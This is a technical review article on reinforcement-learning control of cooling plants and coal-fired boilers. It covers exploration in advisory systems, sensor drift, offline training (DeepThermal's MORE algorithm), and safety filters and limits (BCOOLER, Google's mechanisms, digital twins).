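When a person has to carry out the action, the system can explore only by asking them to try a setting. An operator may be happy to try B, since its average prediction is better than A's. But suppose candidate D is predicted to use 510 ± 60 kW. Its exploring score of 450 beats A's 495, but on average it should use 10 kW more than A. The only reason to try it is to find out whether the prediction is wrong. Running D for five minutes uses less than 1 kWh extra, so the energy hardly matters. The operator's time probably does matter, and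 so does having to explain an odd setting if something goes wrong, so fourteen such requests a day would be a lot to ask.

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) studies a related problem in which a series of people each choose once between two options. An adviser sees all the results and can recommend an option but cannot impose one. If the adviser shows everyone the full history, each person picks whichever option looks better, and the option that looked worse at the start may never be tried. Slivkins proves that the probability of this is at least the difference between the two options' initial expected payoffs, where payoffs range from 0 to 1. For example, if the expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.5, there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries the second option, however many people choose.

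His solution, "hidden persuasion", is for the adviser to give only a recommendation, which is usually good advice but is occasionally made to explore. The person cannot tell whether the adviser is recommending the second option because it looks better in the data or to collect more data. If exploration is rare enough, following the recommendation is still the better choice on average.

The theorem explains why operators who see all the evidence may leave a promising setting untested, but the remedy looks wrong for a plant. An operator reviews suggestions to catch bad ones and is responsible for the result, so the software should not hide that a suggestion is an experiment. The model also fits a plant poorly because each person in it acts once and gains nothing from what later people learn, whereas an operator returns for the next shift and can use the result. *Exploration and Incentives in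 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a model somewhat closer to a plant, in which people act repeatedly and their actions change the conditions they face next.

Agreeing openly on when to explore is the more natural approach, and facilities have wanted a say even under direct control. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper from the BCOOLER team, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) report that engineers must negotiate the exploration schedule with the facility, which often wants the system to start exploiting what it has learned sooner. In an advisory system, the operator and engineers could agree to run a few trials a week at times of low load and label each one. A few trials a week would produce far less data than BCOOLER's 14 a day. Some sites allow no exploration. Ali and colleagues had "no licence to explore" and now train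 their controller only on recorded operation.

### Sensors that drift or stop reporting

All of these calculations depend on sensor readings staying consistent from month to month, but temperature sensors drift. At BCOOLER's sites, readings of water at nearly the same point sometimes differed by a couple of degrees. Luo and colleagues give an example in which an upper limit of 45°F applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while each chiller controlled its water temperature using its own sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor measured 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned from the records that it could set the chiller to 47°F and stay within the limit.

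Nobody had programmed this correction, and it saved energy. But it would look like a mistake to an operator who knew the limit and didn't know the sensor was faulty.

But the correction becomes wrong if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, because a setpoint of 47°F then produces water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. Daily retraining may be slow to fix this. One day adds 288 examples to roughly 10,000 from the past month, so about 97% of the data still reflect the old offset. The networks might adapt sooner if their inputs include readings from both sensors, which would reveal the change. Until they adapt, an operator who knows about the recalibration can reject the suggestion.

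The faulty sensor could also be the one in the main pipe. BCOOLER treats that sensor's reading as correct because the limit refers to it. If the sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F when the reading is 45°F, and the software will treat the limit as satisfied. Ensemble uncertainty can't be relied on to reveal the error, because all ten networks learned from the same sensor and can give the same wrong answer. Somebody has to check the sensor against a reliable thermometer.

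Equipment also changes. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up on their heat exchangers, and recover at once after cleaning. During BCOOLER's live tests, engineers also changed several times the software that passed its actions to the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that researchers have seen learned cooling control get worse in the field as conditions change. Researchers can study the problem in simulation, where the true temperature is known. Chervonyi and colleagues built a simulator that can add drift to its sensors, but their reported benchmarks cover other tasks.

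Readings also go missing, and the networks need a number for every input. The software has to fill the gap somehow:

- BCOOLER looks back over a short, adjustable period and uses an earlier reading from the same sensor. This works for a brief gap in a slowly changing temperature, but less well if a pump has just switched off.
- Evans and colleagues suggest replacing a missing value with that variable's mean. During a heatwave, the mean outdoor temperature could be far too low.
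- Ali and colleagues keep a memory of each sensor for each five-minute slot of the day. Every new reading counts for half of the stored value and the older readings for the other half, so a missing value at 3 pm comes mainly from the last few afternoons. Filled-in values never enter the memory.

All three methods produce plausible numbers, so the networks may agree closely even when those numbers don't match the plant's actual state. The uncertainty estimate would then be too low. An advisory system can at least mark a suggestion that relies on a filled-in reading, so that the operator knows to check the gauge.

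Some sensor readings are wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck on one value, sudden jumps and physically impossible numbers. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but engineers noticed others only by watching how BCOOLER behaved. These errors are more urgent for the hotel system's forecasting model, which updates after every five-minute cycle, because a single false reading affects it immediately. Ali and colleagues therefore replace any temperature outside a physically possible range with the nearest limit, and cap how much the model can change in one cycle. When they replayed hotel data containing three sudden spikes, the forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles, or 45 minutes at most.

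### Effects that last minutes, hours or weeks

A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, so a 15-minute forecast covers it. Turning off a chiller commits the plant for longer because of the two-hour restriction on switching, and BCOOLER's networks do not forecast that far ahead. The order in which the chillers start has to balance their running time over several weeks.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by no longer using the networks for the slow decisions. They wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose the number of chillers. BCOOLER applied those rules first, and the search then chose the remaining settings for that number. The team left the starting order out of the live tests. An advisory system could likewise show the operator a chiller plan that changes every few hours, separately from the suggested temperatures and flows.

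In BCOOLER, hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. Chervonyi and colleagues consider this the most important decision in running a cooling plant, since chillers use the most power. The savings of 9% and 13% at the two sites therefore came from the whole system, and the published tests do not separate the networks' share from that of the new rules.

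## How can a system that advises operators be trained on plant records alone?

BCOOLER tried settings on a working plant and learned from the results. Many plants would not allow this, but they store years of sensor readings. Offline reinforcement learning uses such records to learn a policy without trying any actions on the plant during training. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021; published in the AAAI 2022 proceedings) describes an advisory system trained this way on one to two years of operating records from coal-fired power plants in China. Operators carried out its suggestions by hand. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first use of offline reinforcement learning for a critical control task in the real world.

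### What the records leave out

Operators keep a boiler within a range of settings they know, so the records contain no evidence about settings outside that range. Suppose they always kept one air valve between 40% and 60% open, and the boiler's efficiency stayed between 93.0% and 93.4%. A neural network trained on these records will still predict an efficiency for a valve that is 20% open. If it wrongly predicts 95%, the policy will learn to close the valve to 20%. One attempt on a live plant would expose the error, but offline training can't correct it because the records don't show what happens at that setting.

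This problem is generally called distribution shift. Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues (2025) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes* as the difference between the states and actions in the records and those of the learned policy.

Searching for the best action makes the errors worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate settings are equally good, and the network's predictions for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The policy will choose the setting with the highest prediction, which will typically be about 1.6 points too high.

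Temporal-difference learning can then spread the error, because its training targets include the network's own estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, overestimating one state's value by 10 units makes the target for the previous state 9.9 units too high. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such errors build up quickly and mislead the policy. BCOOLER does not spread errors this way because its networks learn from recorded outcomes. It still picks the lowest of many predictions, which is one reason it needs a penalty for uncertainty.

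The usual defence is to keep the learned policy close to what operators did, which limits both the damage and the improvement. The policy can still improve on the records somewhat because operators do not all perform equally well. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022), which applies offline learning to a simulated distillation process, explains that a policy can't learn operations missing from the data but can combine parts of recorded operations into a better one. For example, it could combine one shift's smooth load increase with another shift's more efficient running once the load is steady. In the distillation tests, an agent that learned by interacting with the simulator still performed better than one that learned from records.

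Nievas and colleagues tested how much the variety of the records matters in press hardening, where a machine presses a hot metal sheet into shape inside a die that also cools it. The policy separately chooses a pressing time and a time for letting the die cool, each 5, 10 or 15 seconds, so it has nine possible actions. It loses one point for each second and 10,000 points for a part that is still hotter than 160°C. They created five datasets with exploration rates from 0 to 0.8, and trained policies with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. They found that offline learning could improve on both the policy behind the data and supervised learning that copies it, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on how good and how exploratory the original policy was.

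### When a setting never changes

Luo and colleagues first trained BCOOLER's networks on less than a year of records from a plant that followed fixed rules, which had kept many settings the same throughout. The networks often used only the sensor readings to predict power and ignored the settings. Their predictions were still accurate on the records, because a setting that never changes cannot explain why power rises or falls. But a network that ignores the condenser-water setpoint predicts the same power at 70°F as at 74°F, so it cannot help choose between them.

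Ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests of cause and effect. Each test takes one moment from the records, changes a single setting while everything else stays fixed, and compares the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expect. One test starts with the chillers set to 42°F and moves the setpoint up or down by half a degree. Another goes from two chillers to one at a low load, which should reduce power. The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and historical data, and combined the results into one score:

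$$\text{error} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{|\Delta\hat{y}_{d,r} - \Delta y_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]$$

Here $\Delta\hat{y}_{d,r}$ is the predicted change for relationship $r$ at moment $d$, $\Delta y_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ is a scale that allows errors in kilowatts to be averaged with errors in degrees. If a warmer setpoint should cut power by 4 kW and the scale is 8 kW, a network that ignores the setpoint predicts no change and has an error of 0.5. A network that predicts a cut of 3 kW has an error of 0.125.

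This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. But it measures agreement with what engineers already believe, so learning a real effect they did not know about could lower a network's score.

To make the networks respond to the settings, the team gave them fewer inputs. They started with the few settings that directly affect each prediction, then added a handful of important sensor readings. They tried to leave out significant confounders, such as readings that rise and fall together with a setting, because these let a network predict well without using the setting. The team accepted that this sometimes made the networks less accurate on the records.

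The networks had still not learned some relationships, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps affects total energy use, even though those pumps use a lot of power. To fix this, the team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own exploration and discarded the records from the old rules, which were about ten times as numerous. They suspected that the rules had tied the pumps too closely to other conditions. For example, if a second pump always starts when the load is high, a model trained on those records cannot separate the pump's power use from the effect of the load.

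A system that can learn only from plant records can't use this last remedy. It may need it less if people ran the plant, because operators' settings differ from shift to shift and vary more than those of a fixed rule. But operators also choose settings in response to conditions. Suppose they open an air valve further whenever the coal is wet, and wet coal burns less efficiently. The records will then associate an open valve with low efficiency, and a model without data on the coal may wrongly predict that closing the valve would raise efficiency. DeepThermal's inputs include the coal's chemical properties, which helps in this case.

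Plant documents could provide some of the missing information. In *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*, Zong, Jia and He (2026) propose that, before training starts, a large language model read equipment descriptions and operating procedures and list which reading each setting affects, in which direction and after what delay. A numerical model would then estimate the current strength of each effect from recent history. BCOOLER's engineers used similar relationships to test their networks, whereas this method would build them into the learning. Zong and colleagues present the method as a hypothesis and report no experiments. They also designed it for learning through limited interaction with a plant, so it is unclear whether it would help with purely offline training.

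### The boiler as a learning problem

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators adjust the air valves at these openings so that a large fireball forms in the centre of the furnace. Too little air leaves some coal unburned, and too much carries heat out with the exhaust gas. Operators must also meet electricity demand, keep the furnace pressure negative and limit pollution.

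Zhan and colleagues collected readings from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. They merged variables that measured similar things or whose values changed together, which left 100 to 170 state readings and 30 to 50 actions, depending on the plant. One record every 20 to 30 seconds gave one to two million records per unit. They left out very old data because the equipment had changed since.

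The reward combines combustion efficiency with the reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants:

$$r_t = 0.8\,\text{Effi}_t + 0.2\,\text{Emi}_t$$

Separate cost functions penalize the unit for breaking limits, for example on load, furnace pressure or temperature. Experts chose the weights that combine these penalties into one cost, and the weights reflect the plants' main interest in efficiency.

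### How MORE learns a policy

DeepThermal uses a learning algorithm called MORE (model-based offline reinforcement learning with restrictive exploration). The algorithm first learns a simulator from the plant records, then trains the policy in it while limiting how much the training relies on the simulator's predictions.

Other companies use simulators to avoid experiments on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one for choosing airflow setpoints, where learning online could let servers overheat. Zhan and colleagues considered an accurate physical simulator of a boiler impossible to build, partly because some areas are too hot for sensors. They instead trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The first of its three parts predicts the coal-grinding stage, the second uses that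 result to predict burning, and the third uses the burning stage to predict the steam. Given the current state and a set of actions, the simulator predicts the next state, the reward and the costs.

Zhan and colleagues report that their simulator had much smaller prediction errors than four standard methods. One of their measures is probably mislabelled, because they give the simulator a root mean squared error of 0.00065 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, and the first can never be smaller than the second over the same predictions. If the first figure is the mean squared error, the simulator still has a lower root mean squared error than the next-best method, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.6. Either way, accuracy on recorded operation is weak evidence of accuracy at settings that operators never used, as BCOOLER's networks showed.

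MORE also trains a policy network and several critics, which are networks that estimate the long-run total reward or cost of an action. It first trains all of them on real records only. Then, in each round, the algorithm takes a batch of recorded moments and runs the simulator forward from each one, with the current policy choosing the actions. Every simulated step must pass through two filters.

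The first filter tests whether the simulator's prediction is stable. MORE adds small random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the state $s$ and action $a$, and measures how much the output of the simulator $f$ varies:

$$u(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}_i\left[f\big((s,a)+\epsilon_i\big) - f(s,a)\right]$$

The filter discards a simulated step unless its $u$ is below a threshold $l_u$, which engineers set at a percentile of $u$ in the plant records. If they choose the 70th percentile, a simulated step passes if it is more stable than the least stable 30% of recorded steps. A lower percentile makes the filter stricter.

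Stability alone can be misleading. If a simulator has learned to predict without using a valve's setting, changing that setting does not change the prediction, and the step can look very reliable. The second filter gives some protection against this by checking whether the combination of state and action resembles the records. MORE does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. Combinations that are common in the records get a high density score $p_m$, which approximates a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability density, and unusual ones get a low score. Steps that score above a threshold $l_p$ count as familiar and enter the training data unchanged.

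Unfamiliar steps stay in the training data too, but with a smaller reward:

$$\hat{r} \leftarrow \frac{\hat{r}}{1 + \left[\kappa\,(l_p - p_m)\right]^+}$$

The symbol $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$, the value in the researchers' benchmark tests, a step whose density score is 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward, and one that is 1.0 below keeps a sixth. This only works because all rewards are positive, since dividing a negative reward would raise it. The policy can therefore still learn to use an unfamiliar setting, but only if the predicted benefit outweighs the penalty.

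MORE mixes the real records with both kinds of simulated step and updates the critics on the mixture. It trains two reward critics, $Q_{r_1}$ and $Q_{r_2}$, and uses the lower of their estimates to counter the tendency to overestimate. For costs it has one critic, $Q_c$, because taking the lower of two cost estimates would make dangerous actions look safer. The policy then solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{j=1,2} Q_{r_j}(s,a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,a) - l\big)\right]$$

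where $l$ is the allowed cost and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. After each policy update, MORE changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \left[\lambda + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)] - l\big)\right]^+$$

Suppose the allowed cost $l$ is 10, the Lagrange multiplier is 2 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. If the policy's expected cost is 14, the multiplier rises to 2.4, and the next update puts more weight on the limits. If the expected cost is 6, the multiplier falls to 1.6. The engineers do not have to guess the balance between efficiency and safety in advance, although experts still choose $l$ and the weights of the individual limits. Because the condition applies to the average expected cost, it does not guarantee that each suggestion is safe.

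How strict the filters should be depends on the records. Zhan and colleagues studied this on a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to run. Looser thresholds worked better when the data came from a mixture of policies, and stricter ones when it came from a single half-trained policy, which left the simulator less reliable away from the data. A boiler's records probably resemble the second case, since the researchers describe operators' strategies as stereotyped.

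MORE had the highest score on two of six benchmark datasets and came close to the best on several others. But on one dataset it scored 1,264, while an older method that stays near the recorded actions scored 1,752. The researchers left the cost critic out of these comparisons because the tasks had no safety limits. In a separate test that restricted the robot's joint forces, MORE kept the total cost below each of three limits. The researchers did not compare MORE with another algorithm at a power plant, so the plant trials do not show how much its filters contributed.

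### The operator's screen

DeepThermal's software reads live sensor data, and its policy network suggests a value for each control variable. The screen shows each suggestion directly under the current value. The suggestion is red if the two values are far apart and yellow if the difference is medium, and the operator should adjust the setting in both cases. Suggestions can also appear in blue, presumably when the two values are close. An overview screen links to separate screens for stages of the process, such as coal grinding, burning and steam. The burning screen lists suggested positions for the air valves around the furnace.

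The developers redesigned the layout for each plant to match its distributed control system, the software that operators already use to run the equipment, so an operator who sees a red value knows where to find the corresponding control. The overview screen also has fields for information that no sensor provides, including the chemical properties of the coal. Someone has to update these when the coal changes, or the policy will base its suggestions on the previous coal.

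With dozens of suggestions on display, the colours help an operator decide where to start. But they show the size of the difference, not the expected gain in efficiency, so a red valve might matter less than a yellow one.

### The trials at Nanning and Langfang

The Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu power stations used DeepThermal. Zhan and colleagues say they ran tests at all four, with detailed results for Nanning and Langfang. During each test, an operator adjusted the unit according to DeepThermal's suggestions while the researchers recorded its efficiency. The table gives the largest increase in efficiency over the starting value. The units reached that increase in about an hour.

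| Power station | Load (MW) | Largest gain in combustion efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

These gains are in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. In the 200 MW test at Langfang, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, which is 0.65 points, or 0.70% in relative terms. The unit would therefore need about 0.69% less coal to produce the same heat. For Nanning, the text gives only the gains, presumably also in percentage points.

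Other measurements also suggest that combustion improved. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat was leaving through the chimney. NOx fell from 128.46 to 118.61 milligrams per cubic metre. In the 300 MW test, the share of unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. At Nanning, efficiency rose while NOx stayed roughly level.

Half a percentage point matters when most modern units already reach 90% to 94% efficiency. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% gain at a 600 MW unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. At the loads in these tests, the saving would be roughly half that or less, and only if the gain lasted all year. The trials were too short to establish that. The researchers describe them as lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, although by their own times the 300 MW test at Langfang took just over two. The reported gains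 are also peaks, not averages, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

The paper doesn't report how often operators followed the advice, in the tests or in daily use, or how many of the 30 to 50 settings an operator changed during a test. The efficiency gains therefore reflect the operator's decisions as well as the software's advice. The policy would have looked better than it was if an experienced operator skipped its worst suggestions, and worse if an operator skipped good ones.

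Developers can retrain the policy on new records every few months so that it adapts as equipment wears. The new records can also include the results of actions that operators would not have tried without the system's suggestions.

### Later work with recorded data

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues used offline learning in a commercial data centre, where their policy directly controls the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms rather than advising operators. They had 15 to 20 months of records, with about 140,000 and 180,000 samples for the two rooms, far fewer than DeepThermal had. The records also covered a narrow range of operation, because conventional controllers had produced them and some fans had run at almost constant speed for long periods.

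To learn more from limited data, the researchers built a regularity from physics into their model. One part predicts how conditions in the room change forward in time, and another predicts the change backward. Training penalises the model when the two predictions disagree, which rules out many patterns that fit the records only by chance. The policy also has to stay close to recorded actions. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limit. Relative to the servers' energy use, the air-cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under the old controllers.

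Conservative Q-learning, the method from the press-hardening study, was tested on a smaller test installation with 22 servers. It used little energy but did poorly at keeping the air below the temperature limit, even though the method is cautious about unfamiliar actions.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues first evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their outputs without applying them. The data centre's operator then let the chosen policy control four of the eleven cooling units in one room, later six, and finally all eleven. Bloor and colleagues argue that estimating a policy's performance from existing plant records could also make deployment less risky across the process industries. Like training, these estimates are limited by gaps in the data. If operators rarely did what the new policy recommends, the records contain few cases from which to judge it.

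*A data driven multi step temporal difference pretraining framework of deepq network* describes a later boiler agent that learned from operating records to regulate coal feed and air supply. It agreed with expert actions 83.4% of the time and improved energy efficiency by 5.8% over manual operation. The agreement rate measures how well the agent learned to imitate experts, but any improvement has to come from the cases where it differed from them. The efficiency gain is roughly ten times DeepThermal's. A unit already running at 93% combustion efficiency can gain at most seven percentage points, so the two projects probably used different measures or started from very different boilers.

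Bloor and colleagues report that Park and colleagues trained a temperature controller for a chemical-industry distillation column on the column's historical data, then continued training it online for use on the real column. Because people had run the column by hand, the recorded settings tended to change in steps rather than continuously, and the learning method had to allow for that.

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) deals with start-ups and changes of product, which plants often leave to a few expert operators who are now retiring. The method learns from past transitions which region of operation the records cover and what long-run reward an action brings. An optimiser, rather than a fixed policy network, then makes the final choice of action while the plant runs. The researchers tested the method against another offline method on a polymer reactor and a paper machine.

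Imubit, which sells reinforcement learning software for cement plants, says its models learn from years of plant data. Its *Cement process optimization strategies* describes an advisory stage, in which the software recommends kiln firing rates, feed rates and cooler settings while operators keep full control, followed by a stage of direct control. This is a vendor's description without trial results, but the order makes sense for a model trained offline, since operators can check its advice under current conditions before the software takes control.

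Operators' judgements could also help choose between policies. In *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) have a person supervise several offline-trained policies after deployment. The software uses the person's feedback to choose which policy to run next, favouring those that have done well but also trying those it has less data on. In a second version, it uses the feedback to retrain one policy. The researchers tested both versions on robot movement and traffic lights. Feedback would be harder to interpret in a power plant, because an operator may reject a suggestion for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as being busy with an alarm.

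## What keeps suggested actions within safe limits?

A learned policy can suggest a setting that would overheat a server room, whether it was trained on a live plant or from records. Engineers therefore put checks between the policy and the equipment. How strong a guarantee a check provides depends on whether it applies to the setting itself or to the plant's response.

### What a filter can guarantee

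BCOOLER had both action constraints and observation constraints. Software can check an action constraint before a suggestion reaches the plant, so no suggestion will break one unless the code has a bug. Whether the plant meets an observation constraint also depends on the weather and the building, so Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee. They designed BCOOLER to respect observation constraints if its prediction model is correct, and they tolerated small violations.

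A filter based on a learned model guarantees only that the model predicts the process will stay within the listed limits, with some margin, over its 15-minute forecast horizon. It doesn't protect against a wrong forecast, a breach after those 15 minutes, or a breach of a limit that nobody listed.

The search can also make a small error rate matter more. Suppose 1,000 candidates would actually push the water above 45°F, and the filter removes 99% of them, leaving ten. Chillers usually need less power to make warmer water, so those ten will tend to rank near the top, and BCOOLER picks only one candidate. It can therefore choose a bad candidate in far more than 1% of decisions, even if the filter misses only 1% of them.

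Limits on settings can still permit a value that is wrong for the situation. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with equipment faults and had large language models choose the operator's actions. In one test, a drum that collects liquid from a distillation column was leaking. The model lowered the drum's level setpoint to another value in the permitted range, so the plant drew off even more liquid. A protective interlock stopped the plant at about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 when nobody intervened.

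Limits on settings can leave most of the energy saving intact. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, calculated how much energy better settings could save in the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. Limiting how fast pump flow and water temperature could change reduced the saving from 30.1% to 27.8%. They used a model they had checked against a year of Frontier's records, and did not try the settings on the machine.

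### Writing down the limits

Before BCOOLER's live tests, the developers, Trane and the facility managers drew up a list of limits. BCOOLER ended up with 59 on its actions and 24 on its observations. The managers found violations easier to recognise than to list, and they had never had to write their rules as inequalities. Some of the rules were complicated. One capped a measured temperature at a value calculated from six other quantities, a mixture of sensor readings and values that the managers chose and might change. Luo and colleagues do not say what the rule was for, but it looks like a limit that slides with conditions. With invented numbers, and with $T$ as an outdoor temperature between 60 and 90°F, such a limit on water temperature might be:

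$$\text{limit} = \min\big(50,\; 51 - 0.2\,(T - 60)\big)$$

The water may then reach 50°F on a 60°F day, 48°F on a 75°F day and 45°F on a 90°F day. The limit stays constant when it is colder than 60°F or hotter than 90°F outside. A manager might know this rule as "run colder water when it's hot".

Limits that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose two pumps must run whenever two chillers do, each pump must carry at least 1,500 gallons per minute, and the total flow must not exceed 2,800. Together, these rules forbid running two chillers. Luo and colleagues discovered such conflicts when BCOOLER sometimes produced no action because its filters had removed every candidate. They then worked with Trane to find out which limits the plant needed.

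The team found other problems by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the plant's ordinary rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. In one of the live experiments, some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. BCOOLER stayed within its limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The team never ran BCOOLER with the filter off, so the result does not show how many breaches the filter prevented.

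The ordinary rules were also BCOOLER's fallback. The plant returned to them automatically if BCOOLER found no permitted action or exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand to let BCOOLER resume. This stops a faulty controller, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant will meet every limit, since the plant also failed to meet some of them under the ordinary rules.

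An empty list of actions can also mean that the plant is in trouble. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions they evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits. An advisory system should distinguish this from a conflict between badly written rules, because a failing condenser needs immediate attention, whereas an operator can usually leave the settings alone while engineers fix the rules.

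### Google's eight mechanisms

In 2018, Google listed eight safety mechanisms for direct control of its data centres. Gamble and Gao describe most of them in one line each. The table groups them by the problem they address and adds what would happen to each in an advisory system.

| Problem | Google's mechanism | If a person carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prediction | Uncertainty estimation, which removes low-confidence actions | Works as before |
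| Bad prediction | Continuous monitoring for broken limits | Can only warn the operator |
| Bad prediction | Automatic failover to a neutral state | The operator has to restore a safe setting |
| Bad command | Two-layer verification | The second check works only if it covers values entered by hand |
| Lost communication | Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Can reveal that the advice on the screen is old |
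| Lost communication | Rules and heuristics as a backup | The operator has to hand control back to them |
| Bad handover | Smooth transfer during failovers | The operator has to avoid sudden changes |
| Any of these | Human override | The operator can refuse the advice or reverse the change |

Uncertainty estimation filters actions before they are taken, but if the networks give a wrong prediction low uncertainty, the action gets through. Monitoring can then detect the problem only once the plant has started to break a limit. That is soon enough for water that warms over several minutes, but may be too late for a sudden loss of pressure.

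In two-layer verification, cloud software first compares each action with a list of limits the operators defined. The data centre's local control system then compares the command with its own limits. If a software fault changes 45°F to 54°F on the way, the local system can still reject the command. Neither check catches a violation of a rule that is missing from both lists.

Several mechanisms are weaker in an advisory system because the last value the operator entered usually stays in place until somebody changes it. Under direct control, the plant can return to its old rules by itself when the cloud software fails. Engineers could make an operator's entries revert after, say, an hour, but they would have to modify the plant's control system, and advisory systems are attractive partly because they avoid such modifications.

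### What an operator can catch

If an operator had to review BCOOLER's 12 settings every five minutes, they would have 25 seconds for each. With hourly advice, they would have five minutes for each, but only if they did nothing else. Even then, nobody could work out 24 forecasts or the sliding limit above in their head, whereas software can check all 59 action constraints almost instantly. The operator's time is better spent on information the software lacks, such as a pump due for repair, an event that will soon fill a hall, or a gauge reading that differs from the one on the screen.

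The hardest errors to catch are suggested values that look normal. A suggestion may be close to yesterday's even though it is based on an old sensor reading, or is wrong only because of a fault elsewhere in the plant.

Sometimes the suggestion doesn't change when it should. In the earlier example of the miscalibrated chiller, the water becomes too warm once a technician corrects the sensor, but the software may keep suggesting 47°F. Because that matches the current setting, a screen like DeepThermal's will show nothing in red. The operator has to notice that the supply water is too warm. After months of good advice, they may rely too much on the software and be less likely to check.

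### Stale and half-applied advice

The software checks a complete set of settings at one moment, but an operator may apply only some of them or apply them after conditions have changed.

Suppose a building needs 800 tons of cooling. The plant sends out 1,600 gallons of water per minute at 43°F, and the water comes back at 55°F. In US units, the cooling delivered is

$$\text{tons} = \frac{\text{gallons per minute} \times \text{temperature rise in °F}}{24}$$

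which gives 1,600 × 12 / 24 = 800 tons. At 2:00 pm the software suggests two changes. Raising the water temperature to 45°F will save compressor power, and raising the flow to 1,920 gallons per minute will make up for the warmer water, since 1,920 × 10 / 24 is also 800 tons. The combination passes every check.

The operator enters the new temperature, then leaves to deal with an alarm. With the flow still at 1,600 and the water still returning at 55°F, the plant delivers only 667 tons, and the building starts to warm up. The temperature setpoint matches the software's recommendation, so it doesn't look like a mistake. If the operator had changed the flow first, the plant would have wasted some pump power but supplied more than enough cooling.

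At 2:40 the operator returns and enters the suggested flow. All the suggested settings are now in place, but they suit the conditions of 40 minutes ago. A hall has since filled with people, and the building needs 900 tons of cooling.

Software could check in advance whether it is safe for an operator to apply only some of the suggested changes. If each of 12 settings is either changed or not, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations to check, far fewer than the 100,000 candidates BCOOLER evaluates at every step. The software could then suggest a safe order for the changes, or mark settings that the operator must change together.

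*Darpan* (2026) describes a possible remedy for stale advice. Its framework tests actions on simulated copies of computing systems. Because the real system may have changed since the simulation began, the framework checks the chosen action again against the current state before carrying it out. A plant's software could do the same when the operator is about to enter a suggestion. With BCOOLER's networks, rechecking one action would take ten evaluations instead of the million in a full search.

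### Testing an action in a simulated plant

Several recent designs test each action in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant that can start from its current state. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe one for data centres, with one loop between the plant and the twin and another between the twin and a collection of learned policies:

1. The software updates the twin with the latest sensor readings.
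2. Several policies, all trained in the twin, each propose an action.
3. The twin simulates each action. If one breaks a safety limit, the software replaces it with the nearest action in the permitted set.
4. The software selects the best action. An expert may then look at the simulated outcome and approve the action, change it or switch to a more conservative policy.

The last step gives an operator more to evaluate than a setpoint alone. But when the published algorithm replaces an action, it does not simulate the replacement. If the permitted set is wrong, an untested action could reach the expert.

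Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin of a real data centre and used it to compare learned policies with conventional rules. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than the rules, and the air entering the servers stayed between 18 and 27°C and between 30% and 60% humidity throughout. Both results come from the twin, although the researchers describe them as validation on a real-world cooling system.

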